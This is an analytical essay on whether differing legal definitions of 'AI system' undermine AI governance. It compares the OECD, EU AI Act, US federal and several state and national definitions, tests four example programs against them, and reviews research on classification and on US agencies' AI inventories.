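# Do differing legal definitions of "AI system" undermine AI governance?

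## What a legal definition of AI does, and where the main ones came from

A law on artificial intelligence (AI) has to specify which products, people and activities it covers. Most do this by defining "artificial intelligence" or "AI system". Computer scientists have no settled definition for legislators to copy. Researchers have tied intelligence to pursuing complex goals, to learning and to resembling humans, and their methods range from hand-written logical rules to neural networks that learn from data. So parliaments and international bodies have written their own differing definitions, most of them since 2018. The most influential comes from the Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD), an intergovernmental body of mostly rich countries. The European Union uses a close variant. US federal law has two definitions, one of them older than the OECD's.

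A statute's definition of AI determines which programs the statute covers. People who make or use a program outside the definition have no duties under that statute, whatever harm the program can do, though laws on privacy or discrimination may still bind them. Meeting the definition usually settles very little, because other defined terms, called companion terms, determine which duties apply. For example, if a program that ranks job applicants is an AI system under the EU's AI Act of 2024, it will normally need risk management, event logs and human oversight, because the Act lists recruitment as a high-risk use. The duties also depend on the company's role, since a "provider" that builds the program has heavier duties than a "deployer" that uses it. Cavello, Garcia and Tursman (2026) write in *Defining Technologies of Our Time*, a handbook of AI definitions for people who draft laws, that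 companion terms are often just as important as the definition of AI itself.

This makes a broad definition less alarming than it looks. Weitzel, in *Defining Artificial Intelligence* (2025), argues that Microsoft Word and the game Minecraft both satisfy the EU's definition. Even if that is right, neither is ordinarily a high-risk product, and Weitzel concedes that loose boundaries are unlikely to matter much until a high-risk system is involved. Companion terms cannot correct a definition that is too narrow, because they apply only to software that already meets it.

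The exact wording of a definition has also become more important in the United States. Until 2024, federal courts generally deferred to an agency's reasonable reading of an unclear statute. The Supreme Court ended that practice in *Loper Bright*, and Cavello and colleagues conclude that Congress must now get its definitions right in the text. That slightly overstates the change, since Congress can still expressly authorize an agency to define a term, but an agency can no longer count on courts to defer to its reading of a vague one.

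### The OECD's texts of 2019 and 2023

The OECD's member countries began work in 2018 and chose to define "AI system" rather than "AI". OECD staff explain in *What is AI?* that a system is a more tangible subject for policy. The May 2019 definition describes a machine-based system that can, for "human-defined objectives", make predictions, recommendations or decisions that influence real or virtual environments. It adds that such systems operate with varying levels of autonomy, meaning the degree to which they work without human involvement.

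*Defining AI Models and AI Systems* (Sun, Parker and colleagues, 2026) traces much of this to a textbook, Stuart Russell and Peter Norvig's *Artificial Intelligence: A Modern Approach*, which describes an "agent" that perceives its surroundings through sensors and changes them through actuators such as motors. Ordinary decision software fits this description badly, because a program that computes a credit score, for example, has no actuator. The OECD's expert group dealt with this by allowing a person to serve as the actuator, so a bank employee who acts on the score completes the system. Sun and colleagues consider this a source of confusion, and it is odd as engineering. But it is convenient for regulators, because much of the software that people want regulated only advises a lender or an official.

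On 8 November 2023 the OECD replaced the text of its definition. It changed "human-defined" objectives to "explicit or implicit" ones, and replaced the wording that a system "makes" predictions with "infers, from the input it receives, how to generate outputs". It also added "content" to the list of outputs, and added adaptiveness after deployment to the second sentence, which already covered autonomy. In March 2024 it published an explanatory memorandum (OECD, 2024).

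The change to objectives reflects how developers now build these systems. The OECD counts objectives that a programmer writes into the code, the unstated purpose behind a driving system's rule such as "stop at a red light", and objectives that a language model picks up from its training data, which its engineers may not know about. Weitzel objects that even the new wording misses a "rogue" system, whose goals conflict with those its makers gave it, because in ordinary English an implicit objective is one that an explicit objective implies. The OECD answers most of that objection in its memorandum, where it counts objectives learned from training data whether or not anybody intended them. But the memorandum doesn't bind courts, and a judge could use the ordinary English meaning instead.

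"Infers" is harder to interpret. Engineers usually use "inference" to mean the step in which a finished system turns an input into an output, and in that sense a pocket calculator infers. The OECD meant the phrase to cover the building phase as well, when a machine derives a model from data, so the words "how to" are important. A calculator's designers worked out how it should add, whereas a spam filter can learn from old e-mail which messages to block. The distinction is less clear for older, rule-based AI, which the OECD also wants the definition to cover. Its example is Deep Blue, IBM's chess computer. Engineers gave Deep Blue the rules, which are enough for legal moves, but it found good moves largely by searching through possible continuations. The OECD sets no threshold for how much reasoning of this kind is enough and accepts that there is "no clear red line" between AI and other software.

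According to Cavello and colleagues, drafters added "content" after ChatGPT's release in 2022 to make sure that their definitions covered programs that write text and make images. The addition may have been technically unnecessary, because AI researchers call any estimate of an unknown value a prediction, including a chatbot's choice of its next word. But a court might not read "prediction" that broadly. Adaptiveness matters because a safety check done at release may no longer hold if the system keeps learning afterward. The OECD's definition sets no minimum for adaptiveness or autonomy, and states only that systems vary in both.

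All this makes the definition very broad, and the OECD knew it. The definition is part of a non-binding recommendation and covers systems "ranging from simple to complex". The OECD advises that anyone who applies it in a specific context may need further criteria to narrow it.

### How the EU arrived at Article 3(1)

The European Commission's proposal of April 2021 instead defined an AI system as software that is built with one or more techniques listed in an annex and generates outputs for human-defined objectives. The annex had three groups: machine learning; logic- and knowledge-based approaches; and statistical approaches, together with search and optimisation methods. The Commission could update the list as technology changed.

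A list of techniques is easy to check, but the third group covered a lot of ordinary software, including many spreadsheets that contain a statistical method. A dispute over "broad" and "narrow" definitions followed. Sun and colleagues credit a 2024 study by Trincado Castán for the history of this dispute. The broad camp wanted to cover every technique that anyone considers AI, as well as other software, while the narrow camp wanted to cover only specific techniques. Each had a fair point. A person denied a loan because of a crude formula is no better off than one denied because of a neural network, but a law that covers every formula regulates software in general.

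In December 2022 the Council, where the member states' governments sit, dropped the annex, moved two of its groups into the article itself and left out the statistical group. Its version covered systems that infer how to achieve objectives using machine learning or logic- and knowledge-based approaches. The wording of this abandoned draft survives almost unchanged in two of the texts that Weitzel collected, a Spanish royal decree of 2023 and a Brazilian bill. The European Parliament's version of June 2023 had no list of techniques, and it already contained the phrases "explicit or implicit objectives" and "physical or virtual environments".

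So when the OECD adopted its revision that November, several of the new words had already appeared in Brussels. The borrowing ran in both directions. Sun and colleagues quote the OECD's stated aim of supporting "broad alignment" with the process in the EU, and describe the two texts as a feedback loop. *OECD updates definition of Artificial Intelligence*, a notice on a German legal website, reported at the time that the EU's rules would probably take over the new wording. The EU's negotiators reached their political agreement a month later, and the final Article 3(1) follows the OECD's 2023 text almost word for word. (Cavello and colleagues list the Act among the users of the 2019 wording. That is a slip: neither "infers" nor "explicit or implicit" occurs in the 2019 definition.)

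The last difference is that the OECD puts autonomy and adaptiveness in a separate, descriptive sentence, while the EU includes both in the definition itself. An AI system is one "designed to operate with varying levels of autonomy" that "may exhibit adaptiveness". The word "may" makes adaptiveness optional, but autonomy looks more like a condition. A recital, part of the Act's explanatory preamble, describes autonomy as "some degree of independence of actions from human involvement". The same recital places inference above "basic data processing". Weitzel calls this incoherent, because Alan Turing showed that a very simple machine, which reads and changes symbols on a tape, can carry out any computation. The computer science is correct, but the objection is too broad, since it would defeat any attempt to tell kinds of software apart by what they do. The more serious complaint is that "basic"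 is vague, and the Commission has since issued guidelines on where the line falls.

### Two definitions inside one government

Congress wrote its first statutory definition of AI in August 2018, before the OECD had published anything. Section 238(g) of the defense authorization act for fiscal year 2019 provides that the term "includes" five things. In short, they are:

- systems that perform tasks in unpredictable circumstances "without significant human oversight", or that learn from experience;
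- systems that solve tasks requiring human-like perception, cognition, planning or similar abilities;
- systems "designed to think or act like a human";
- techniques, including machine learning, that approximate a cognitive task;
- systems "designed to act rationally", such as software agents and robots that pursue goals.

A system has to match only one item to qualify, and "includes" leaves the list open. Mark Dalton, who wrote the entry on this text for Cavello and colleagues, attributes its breadth to the Department of Defense's need for a common vocabulary to coordinate its branches and justify its budgets. The definition determined what received money and oversight from a senior official, so covering too much did little harm. Dalton considers the same text a poor fit for regulation, where precision matters more. The third item, which covers systems that act like a human, illustrates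 the problem. ELIZA, a chatbot from the 1960s, matched keywords to stock replies from a script of a page and a half, as Weitzel recounts, and it fooled many people. It would have a decent claim to qualify under this item, while a powerful program that doesn't behave like a human would have to qualify under another.

The National AI Initiative Act of 2020, which became law on 1 January 2021, uses the OECD's 2019 wording almost verbatim, including "human-defined objectives". It adds that the system perceives environments, abstracts its perceptions into models, and uses "model inference" to formulate options. Congress did not repeal the earlier definition in section 238(g), and the executive branch uses both. Cavello and colleagues note that many executive orders under Presidents Biden and Trump refer to the 2020 Act. Memorandum M-25-21, the White House budget office's 2025 instructions to agencies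 on their own use of AI, refers to section 238(g). An official can therefore work under one definition when carrying out a presidential order and under another when deciding which agency programs need safeguards.

The 2020 Act does not include the OECD's revision either. President Biden issued his main order on AI, which used the older wording, nine days before the OECD replaced that wording.

Outside legislation, the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), the US standards agency, included its own definition in a voluntary risk framework in 2023. NIST credits the OECD's 2019 text and ISO/IEC 22989, a 2022 international standard on AI terminology. ISO's definition covers an "engineered system" that generates content, forecasts, recommendations or decisions for human-defined objectives. NIST combined the two as "engineered or machine-based" and dropped "human-defined". Weitzel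 prefers NIST's wording to either OECD version because it leaves no argument about whose objectives count. A 2017 guide to process automation from the engineers' association IEEE instead treats AI as a combination of techniques that produces insights at or above human capability, which, read literally, excludes systems that perform worse than people.

| Text | Objectives | Outputs named | Inference | Autonomy and adaptiveness |
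|---|---|---|---|---|
| Section 238(g), 2018 | Goals, in the fifth item only | None | Absent | Little human oversight or learning, in the first item only |
| OECD, 2019 | Human-defined | Predictions, recommendations, decisions | Absent | Varying autonomy |
| 2020 Act | Human-defined | As OECD 2019 | Use of a model to formulate options | Neither |
| ISO/IEC 22989, 2022 | Human-defined | Content, forecasts, recommendations, decisions | Absent | Neither |
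| NIST, 2023 | Any given set | As OECD 2019 | Absent | Varying autonomy |
| OECD, 2023 | Explicit or implicit | Adds content | How to generate outputs | Both vary |
| EU Article 3(1), 2024 | Explicit or implicit | As OECD 2023 | How to generate outputs | Varying autonomy; adaptiveness optional |

### How far apart the definitions are

Weitzel collected 100 policies from 62 jurisdictions and international bodies and coded their wording by hand. Thirty-two did not define AI, and the definitions in the other 68 varied widely. Of those 68, 54 (about four in five) mentioned autonomy or decision-making, 48 called AI a system, 46 mentioned learning or adapting, 36 compared AI with human beings, and 31 (fewer than half) mentioned inference or reasoning.

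Weitzel claims that a quarter of the jurisdictions surveyed use definitions that would treat a dollar-store calculator as AI, though the abstract gives a sundial as the example instead. The argument depends on how words such as "machine" and "infer" are read. On Weitzel's reading, a chart that converts cups to litres derives new information from an input by means of a model (0.24 litres to the cup), and so do a thermometer and a sundial. This is persuasive for definitions that require only an engineered thing with an output, but much less so for those that require a system to infer *how* to produce the output. The figure is also hard to check, because the section Weitzel cites for it counts the elements of definitions and doesn't report how many definitions would cover a calculator.

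There are other reasons to treat the survey with caution. One person did the coding, and Weitzel acknowledges that the list is not comprehensive. It mixes statutes with national strategies and summit declarations, and it includes the OECD's definition twice. The stated aim was to collect enacted or adopted policies, but the list also includes bills, among them a California one that the governor vetoed. A sentence that supposedly exempts calculators from the EU Act appears in the survey's appendix as part of a British bill on public-sector algorithms.

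Several of the 32 policies without a definition of AI are declarations from the G7, the G20 and the AI summits at Bletchley and Seoul. These impose no legal duties, so they don't need a definition to determine what they cover. Six of the 32 are Chinese, and at least one of those, the 2023 measures on generative AI, makes its scope clear without defining AI by describing the services it covers.

Sun and colleagues reached what sounds like the opposite result, finding that most regulatory and standards definitions go back to OECD texts. They reviewed more than 80 regulatory, standards and policy documents, focusing mainly on the EU, the United States and China, and screened 896 academic papers. Some of the links to the OECD are explicit, as with NIST. Others rest on similar wording and supporting documents, as with the EU Act, whose articles do not cite the OECD.

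The two findings are more compatible than they seem, because Weitzel gives an Icelandic policy paper, which describes AI as getting machines to do human work, the same weight as the EU Act. Strategies often compare AI with human beings, while the definitions in texts that bind people, or that others use as models, are more alike. In the appendix, the Council of Europe's treaty on AI and the laws of some US states stay close to the OECD's 2023 text. Canada's 2022 bill listed genetic algorithms and neural networks, but a later amendment proposed defining AI as a system that "makes inferences" to generate output. Section 238(g) is the most important exception.

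Definitions with a common source can still differ in scope, though. Peru's AI law and the US Act of 2020 draw on the 2019 wording and the EU Act on the 2023 wording, so "human-defined" appears in the first two but not in the third. None of the policies in Weitzel's survey defines "system", so if a hiring program needs a weather service to estimate how many outdoor workers to recruit, the definitions don't settle whether the weather service is part of a high-risk AI system. Sun and colleagues find a similar problem with "model", which in the OECD's 2019 documents meant a representation of a system's surroundings and by 2024 could also mean almost any function from inputs to outputs. The EU Act gives separate duties to model providers and system providers, so its regulators need to distinguish models from systems, which the OECD never had to do.

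## Checking whether the same software counts as AI under different laws

Differences in wording matter only if they change the result for some actual program. Most AI laws lead to the same six questions, in this order:

1. Is the program machine-based?
2. Does it have an objective?
3. Does it infer how to produce its output, or does it only carry out steps that people worked out in full?
4. Can the output influence a physical or virtual environment?
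5. Does an exclusion apply?
6. Does a companion term then attach a duty?

Almost all software passes the questions about machines, objectives and influence. All software runs on a machine, and even a biological computer counts as one under the European Commission's *Commission Guidelines on the definition of an artificial intelligence system* (2025). Every program serves some purpose, and its output influences an environment as soon as somebody acts on it. The Commission also requires autonomy, but a program that turns typed-in data into an output by itself has enough. So whether software counts as AI nearly always depends on inference and on the exclusions.

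Four programs show how:

- A points table for a welfare benefit. Officials decided that, say, each child earns two points and rent arrears earn three, and the program adds them up.
- A credit scorecard. This one is a logistic regression, a formula that turns a weighted sum of facts about an applicant into a probability of default. A computer chose the weights that best fit past loans.
- A weather forecast that applies the equations of physics to sensor readings.
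- A customer chatbot built on a large language model.

### The results

Colorado's 2024 AI Act used the OECD's 2023 wording but left out the sentence on autonomy and adaptiveness. California's AB 2885, in effect since 1 January 2025 according to the National Law Review, covers an "engineered or machine-based system" that can infer how to generate outputs. South Korea's AI Basic Act, in CSET's English translation (*Framework Act on the Development of Artificial Intelligence and Establishment of Trust*, 2025), defines AI as the electronic implementation of human intellectual abilities such as learning, reasoning and judgment. It then defines an AI system as an AI-based system that "infers results" such as predictions.

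| Text | Points table | Credit scorecard | Weather forecast | Chatbot | What decides the hard cases |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| OECD, 2023 | Unclear | Yes | Unclear | Yes | "Infers how to", with no threshold |
| EU Article 3(1) | No | Unclear | No | Yes | Recital 12 and the Commission's guidelines |
| Section 238(g), 2018 | Unclear | Yes | Unclear | Yes | What counts as a "cognitive task" |
| 2020 Act | Unclear | Yes | Unclear | Yes | Whether its second sentence is a condition |
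| Colorado, 2024 (repealed) | Unclear | Yes | Unclear | Yes | As OECD |
| California AB 2885 | Unclear | Yes | Unclear | Yes | As OECD |
| South Korea | Unclear | Yes | Unclear | Yes | What counts as a human intellectual ability |

The chatbot counts as AI under all the laws. The 2020 Act leaves slight doubt because its list of outputs doesn't mention generated content. But Nathan Walker, who wrote the entry on that Act for Cavello and colleagues, argues that the Act probably covers chatbots because they generate text by prediction.

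The scorecard counts almost everywhere, because a machine derived its weights from data. That is enough for "infers how to" on the OECD's reading, for the item on learning in section 238(g), and for the Korean reference to learning. The legislative committee that examined California's bill explained inference in the same way. In the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *AB 2885* (2024), a model is what a program develops during training, and the use of such a model separates AI from other software. (A page earlier, the same analysis describes AI as "not fundamentally different from other computer functions".)

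The points table and the forecast are harder to classify because people wrote their rules. Mark Dalton thinks the phrase "approximate a cognitive task" in section 238(g) could cover rule-based systems, and deciding who qualifies for a benefit is arguably a cognitive task. Both programs satisfy the first sentence of the 2020 Act's definition, which doesn't require inference. The second sentence describes AI systems as turning what they perceive into models "in an automated manner". If that is a requirement, the points table fails it, but the forecast might meet it, since forecasting software automatically turns sensor readings into a model of the atmosphere. Under Korea's definition, it is unclear whether a program implements human judgment when officials did all the judging beforehand.

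Most of the variation in the table is between definitions that settle whether the software counts as AI and definitions that don't. Only the EU's row contains a "no", and it depends on Recital 12, which excludes systems that run on "rules defined solely by natural persons". The wording of Article 3(1) isn't enough on its own to exclude them. The EU and OECD definitions are nearly the same, and the EU's row is more definite mainly because EU institutions have written more about what the words mean.

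### Mitchell's weather forecast

In her entry on the OECD's 2023 definition for Cavello and colleagues, AI researcher Margaret Mitchell uses weather forecasting to show that the definition is too broad. A traditional forecasting system receives temperature, pressure, humidity, wind and satellite readings, processes them with equations from fluid dynamics and thermodynamics, and outputs predictions. Those predictions influence the physical environment when people put on coats or farmers decide when to plant. Hardly anyone calls such a system AI, yet it appears to meet every part of the definition.

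The OECD's explanatory memorandum gives a partial answer in how it interprets "infers how to". Physicists rather than a machine derived the equations in a traditional forecast, so there is a good case that the forecast falls outside the definition. But the OECD also wanted to include older, rule-based AI, so the question remains open. The ambiguity matters more in the laws that copied the definition than in the original text, which the OECD wrote only "for purposes of the recommendation".

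Mitchell also makes the opposite complaint, that the definition misses rule-based and statistical systems such as ELIZA and Deep Blue because they don't infer anything. The two complaints can't both be right under a single meaning of "infer", because if running the equations of physics is inference, so is searching through chess moves. She is still right on the more basic point that the word has both a technical and an everyday meaning and the drafters did not choose between them.

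### How the Commission reads nearly the same words

The Commission published the final version of its guidelines on 29 July 2025. They do not bind anyone, and only the Court of Justice of the EU can give an authoritative interpretation. Like the OECD, the Commission reads "infers how to" as covering the building phase, and it accepts both machine learning and systems that reason from knowledge that experts have encoded. It then places four kinds of software outside the definition:

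- Software that improves or speeds up mathematical optimisation. One example is a satellite system that uses machine learning to allocate bandwidth about as well as established methods do.
- Basic data processing, such as sorting a database, ordinary spreadsheets, sales charts and statistical tests on survey results.
- Classical heuristics, meaning rules of thumb that find a good enough answer without learning from data.
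- Simple prediction systems, such as one that always predicts the historical average price of a stock.

The points table falls under basic data processing because it follows fixed rules that people programmed. But the distinction between this and AI is narrow, because the Commission counts early medical expert systems as AI, and these also applied rules that people had written. Unlike the points table, they also had an engine that combined the rules to reach a diagnosis. A benefits program with hundreds of rules, each feeding into others, would start to resemble an expert system.

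The Commission excludes more weather forecasting software than is needed to answer Mitchell's objection. A physics-based forecast stays outside the definition even if it uses machine learning to approximate cloud processes or turbulence, because the learned part only speeds up an established physical model.

The Commission's guidelines conflict directly with the OECD over chess programs. Their example of a classical heuristic, which they don't count as AI, is a chess program that uses minimax, a method that looks ahead assuming each side plays its best move, and scores positions with a formula it did not learn from data. Deep Blue broadly fits that description, and the OECD counts it as AI. The guidelines are also inconsistent on this point, because they list "search and optimisation methods" among the techniques that make software AI.

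The exclusion for simple prediction systems is also odd because it depends on performance. A program falls outside the definition if a basic statistical rule could do as well, even when the developers used machine learning. Read literally, this excludes a neural network that predicts share prices no better than a historical average. A provider could therefore gain or lose duties depending on how predictable the thing its system forecasts is.

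### Regression and the credit-scoring problem

Paragraph 42 of the guidelines, the important one for lenders, excludes systems that improve mathematical optimisation or "accelerate and approximate" well-established optimisation methods, and it names linear and logistic regression as examples. The Commission reasons that "those models have the capacity to infer" but do not go beyond basic data processing. Many years of established use may be a sign that a system does not go beyond such processing.

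Taken literally, the exclusion covers software that speeds up or approximates a regression, so it doesn't cover a credit scorecard, which is itself a regression. But the phrase "those models" suggests that regression itself is excluded. Poretschkin (2026), in *When Do Data-Driven Systems Exhibit the Capability to Infer?*, finds the passage confusing for two reasons. First, Recital 12 treats inference as something that goes beyond basic data processing, so a model can't coherently infer without going beyond it. Second, fitting a regression means solving an optimisation problem (finding the weights with the least error), but so does training any other machine-learning model. The drafting history adds to the confusion because the Council's compromise draft named logistic regression as a machine-learning technique.

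The literal reading is better. The Commission's examples under this heading are physics simulations and satellite links, where machine learning replaces a slow calculation with a faster one. None involves assessing a person. Elsewhere the guidelines treat learning from labelled examples as a standard kind of AI, and a file of past loans marked "repaid" or "defaulted" is a set of labelled examples. But a lender can still point to the wording of paragraph 42, so the entry in the table is "unclear".

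The Act's list of high-risk uses also includes credit scoring, but it covers only "AI systems" that evaluate creditworthiness or set a credit score, so it doesn't settle whether the Act covers scoring by regression. Legislators could consistently have meant to regulate scoring by neural network and leave out regression, but that would be strange policy. Lenders often use logistic regression for scoring, so the exclusion would remove much of the practice that the list was written for. The European Commission's *Draft Guidelines on the classification of high risk AI Annex III* (2026) justify the listing by the risk of discrimination and the fact that a score often determines access to essential services, and both concerns apply whichever mathematical method a lender uses.

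Poretschkin's experiment shows how little may separate a regulated scorecard from an unregulated one. The framework behind it grades systems by how much the data shape the rule that turns inputs into outputs:

- Level 0: people fix the whole rule.
- Level 1: data set only the numbers in a fixed formula, as in plain logistic regression.
- Level 2: data choose among options that people listed in advance, such as which facts about a borrower to use.
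- Level 3: data build the structure of the rule, as in a decision tree.
- Level 4: data also determine how the system represents its inputs, as in a neural network.

If paragraph 42 excludes regression, Level 1 is outside the definition, Level 3 is inside it, and Level 2 is in doubt. If it doesn't, even Level 1 may meet the definition.

The experiment used a public dataset of 150,000 borrowers to build two scorecards, both ending in a logistic regression. For one, a decision tree chose where to divide incomes and other figures into bands, and an automated procedure chose which facts to include. For the other, people made those choices by hand, guided by statistics. Poretschkin places the automated scorecard at Level 3 and the manual one at Level 1. Yet they were almost equally good at ranking borrowers by risk: on a scale where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect, they scored 0.852 and 0.850.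 For some facts, such as the number of minor late payments, they used the same bands. A lender could therefore leave the definition, on the reading that excludes regression, by having staff draw the bands, and its customers would hardly notice a difference. (The grading rests on Poretschkin's own rule that the most data-driven step decides the level of the whole system. The Commission has not adopted it.)

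### Colorado's new law, Canada and Brazil

Colorado's 2024 Act was replaced before it took effect. It had been postponed to 30 June 2026, but Governor Jared Polis signed a new law on 14 May. The new law drops the duty of care against algorithmic discrimination, among other obligations, according to the law firm Ropes & Gray's *Colorado Scales Back AI Law with Targeted Implications for Health Care* (2026). It takes effect on 1 January 2027 unless a pending lawsuit by Elon Musk's company xAI delays it, according to the law firm Davis Wright Tremaine's *Colorado AI Act Repealed and Replaced by Narrower Statute* (2026).

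The new text also abandons the OECD's wording. The Colorado General Assembly's *Senate Bill 26-189* (2026) regulates "automated decision-making technology", which processes personal data and computes an output, such as a score or ranking, that helps somebody make a decision about an individual. The bill has no inference test, so the points table and the scorecard both qualify, and Colorado would not need to interpret paragraph 42. The weather forecast does not qualify because it uses no personal data. The bill excludes spreadsheets that require human analysis and do not use machine learning. An agency that keeps its points table in such a spreadsheet may therefore escape the law, even though the same points in a dedicated program would be covered.

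Canada has no general AI statute, because its bill lapsed when the parliamentary session ended in January 2025. Its federal directive on automated decisions, which applies to the government's own systems, covers any technology that "assists or replaces the judgment of human decision makers". As Cavello and colleagues quote it, the directive names both rules-based systems and regression, so it clearly covers the two cases that are hardest to classify under the EU and OECD definitions. Brazil's Senate passed an AI bill in December 2024 and sent it to the Chamber of Deputies. The Senate's text closely follows the OECD's 2023 wording, including the phrase about inferring how to generate results, and would leave the same two cases unclear.

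### Which of the four programs bring duties

The OECD's definition creates no duties, and neither US federal definition regulates private companies by itself. Under the other laws, the companion terms greatly affect which duties apply.

| Law | Points table | Credit scorecard | Weather forecast | Chatbot |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act | None | High-risk duties, if it is an AI system | None | Telling users that it is AI |
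| Colorado, from 2027 | Notices and human review | Notices and human review | None | Usually none |
| California AB 2885 | Probably none | Inventory entry, if a state agency uses it | None | Usually none |
| South Korea | High-impact duties, if it is AI | High-impact duties | Usually none | Transparency |

Most ordinary uses of the forecast trigger no duties, so Mitchell's objection, even if correct, rarely matters in practice. The European Commission likewise expects the "vast majority" of systems that meet the EU's definition to face no requirements under the Act.

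The points table matters more. Deciding eligibility for public benefits is a high-risk use under the EU's AI Act. An agency that uses a learned model for this has many duties under the Act, but one that scores applicants with a hand-written table has none. The European Commission's draft guidelines on high-risk systems give the example of a system that checks application data against outside databases and then decides on eligibility. Much hand-written software does this, and the example doesn't specify whether the system is learned or hand-written. In Colorado, by contrast, an agency that uses either program in deciding to refuse a benefit must explain the program's role within 30 days. The applicant can then ask the agency to correct wrong data and, where commercially reasonable, to have a human reconsider the decision.

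The EU's duties for the scorecard were due to start in August 2026, as the law firm Addleshaw Goddard notes, but an amendment has postponed them to December 2027. Korea's law has been in force since 22 January 2026, and DLA Piper's *Artificial Intelligence in South Korea* records an amendment that added a definition of training data. Most of the Korean duties apply to "high-impact" AI, meaning AI that could significantly affect life, safety or basic rights and that belongs to a listed area. The listed areas include loan assessment and decisions by public bodies about who qualifies for a service. *One Law Sets South Korea's AI Policy* (2025), from ITIF, a technology policy think tank in Washington, criticises the Korean definition as too broad and proposes limiting it to systems that create new problems for governance. The high-impact test already achieves part of this by limiting which systems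 most of the duties apply to.

The rules for a chatbot depend on its use. The European Commission would classify a chatbot as high-risk if it answers a benefits officer's legal questions about a particular applicant, but would exempt it if it only looks up facts such as the applicant's age. Colorado excludes chatbots that are not intended for important decisions about people, as long as a usage policy forbids such use. A separate California statute, *Business and Professions Code section 22757.1*, reuses the state's AI definition but covers only producers of generative systems with more than a million monthly users.

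California also has a law, *AB 316*, that relies on the general definition of AI with no companion term to narrow it. The law bars defendants who developed, modified or used AI from arguing in court that the AI caused the harm autonomously. A court could therefore have to rule on whether a points table or a physics model "infers". A wrong ruling would do little harm, because the company would lose only that one defence, and few defendants would argue that a points table acted autonomously.

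## Judging what harm the differences have done

Complaints about AI definitions tend to mix three problems:

- Jurisdictions define AI differently, so a product falls under the law in one place and outside it in another.
- One jurisdiction's definition is vague or badly drawn, so the people who apply it disagree about what it covers.
- Jurisdictions impose different duties, even where their definitions match.

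A common definition would fix only the mismatch between jurisdictions. It would not make a vague definition clearer, and it might spread the vagueness. Sun and colleagues conclude that the texts that borrowed the OECD's wording also took on its ambiguities. Differences in duties mostly reflect disagreements about policy, which no definition can settle. So for each reported harm, it helps to ask whether it would still have happened if every legislature had used the same definition.

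### Research statistics

The best-known numbers on the effects of defining AI differently come from research statistics, not from law. In *AI Definitions Affect Policymaking*, a brief from Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), Murdick, Dunham and Melot (2020) built a deliberately simple model of national competition. They took the most-cited 1% of AI articles each year, calculated the shares from institutions in China, the EU and the United States, and looked for the year when China's share overtook the others.

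To do this they had to decide which articles were about AI, and they compared three methods. A search for more than a hundred keywords and patterns found 1.08 million articles published since 2010. A method from the publisher Elsevier that uses machine learning to weight keywords found 1.42 million. CSET's own method, a language model trained on the subject labels researchers give their papers, found 1.73 million. All three methods agreed on only 504,000 articles, or 19% of those that any of them found. That percentage somewhat overstates the disagreement, because the keyword list was much shorter than the others. Nearly half of its articles were on both of the other lists.

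The answer also depended on which part of AI the researchers counted. Under CSET's method, China overtook its rivals in these years:

| Field | China passes the EU | China passes the US |
|---|---|---|
| All AI | 2015 | 2018 |
| Computer vision | 2014 | 2017 |
| Robotics | 2017 | 2019 |
| Natural language processing | 2019 | Not by 2019 |

The Allen Institute for AI, a research institute in Seattle, had projected that China would pass the United States in 2025, seven years later than CSET's date. The two groups' definitions of AI research overlapped by just 29%. But the groups also assigned articles to countries differently, counted citations from different databases and treated ties differently, as Murdick and colleagues acknowledge. The choice of database alone moved the crossover years by one to three years, so the difference in definitions can't explain the whole seven-year gap. Reporting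 the crossover year under the keyword and Elsevier methods, with everything else unchanged, would have been a cleaner test of the definition's effect, but the brief does not do this.

This harm comes from differences between analysts' definitions, not legal ones. Leaving an article out of a keyword-based count has no legal effect. The OECD itself used a separate method to count research. Its AI observatory listed 2.69 million AI articles, only 32% of which matched CSET's. Murdick and colleagues make a good case that a minister who relies on one of these counts could misjudge which country is ahead, but they don't identify a decision that went wrong for this reason.

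### Whether people can apply the terms

Vagueness is easier to test, because researchers can ask different people to classify the same system and compare their answers. Aiken (2021), in *Classifying AI Systems*, did this for CSET with 361 people in the United States, recruited through Amazon's online marketplace for small tasks. Each read short descriptions of several real systems, such as a missile defence system, a credit scorer and the Go-playing program AlphaGo Zero, and classified them using one of four frameworks that CSET had developed with the OECD and the US Department of Homeland Security. Three covered only a system's level of autonomy and impact. The fourth had nine questions, including one about where the system got its abilities.

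The respondents made 1,831 classifications. Aiken counted an answer as consistent if at least 65% of respondents gave it, and as accurate if at least 65% gave the experts' answer. With the best of the short frameworks, answers about impact were both consistent and accurate for five of eight systems, but answers about autonomy were for only two. With the long framework, answers about autonomy were consistent for only one of seven systems, a drug-interaction predictor, and respondents disagreed with the experts about it.

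These results are discouraging because autonomy appears in both the OECD and EU definitions. Another result bears even more directly on which systems the definitions cover. Respondents using the long framework had to say whether a system's abilities came from human knowledge, from data, or from data plus its own experience, which is close to deciding whether it "infers how to" produce its output. Their answers were consistent and accurate only for AlphaGo Zero. For most of the other systems, 50–60% of respondents chose the right answer.

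There are reasons to be cautious about this result. Every system in the experiment was already AI, so nobody had to separate AI from ordinary software. The respondents were members of the public working from brief descriptions, while a regulator can demand technical documents. Aiken also sent the survey to US officials, but only 11 replied, too few to report. Better drafting also helped. Respondents did better when they had a summary chart of the categories, and they judged autonomy better when the levels were called "action", "decision" and "perception" instead of "high", "medium" and "low". So the problem is vagueness, and guidance can reduce it. Respondents also found impact easier to judge than autonomy, which is encouraging for laws that rely on companion terms.

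### What US agencies left out of their inventories

A December 2020 executive order required most federal agencies to publish lists of their AI uses. These agencies all started from the definition in section 238(g), so differences between jurisdictions' definitions can't be why the lists turned out so badly.

For *The Bureaucratic Challenge to AI Governance* (2023), Lawrence, Cui and Ho searched in late 2022 for the AI inventories of 220 agencies and sub-agencies and found none for 168 (76%). Some of those agencies may have had no AI to report, so the researchers looked separately at 49 that an earlier survey had found using machine learning. Of these, 23 (47%) had published no inventory. Section 238(g) names machine learning explicitly, so doubt about the definition is a poor excuse for these 23.

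The gaps within published inventories support the same conclusion. Customs and Border Protection left out the facial recognition system it uses on travellers, although it had a public website about the system. The Department of Energy listed 45 uses from three offices, but another of its offices had advertised more than 60 AI projects two years earlier. Lawrence and colleagues mainly blame a shortage of expertise, staff and committed leadership. They add that vague instructions about which agencies had to report and what counted as AI made matters worse, and they criticise unclear exemptions for research and for AI inside common commercial products. After they released their findings, at least eight agencies published an inventory or an explanation. The agencies may have been responding to publicity, or to Congress having just written the duty into statute, but not to a clearer definition.

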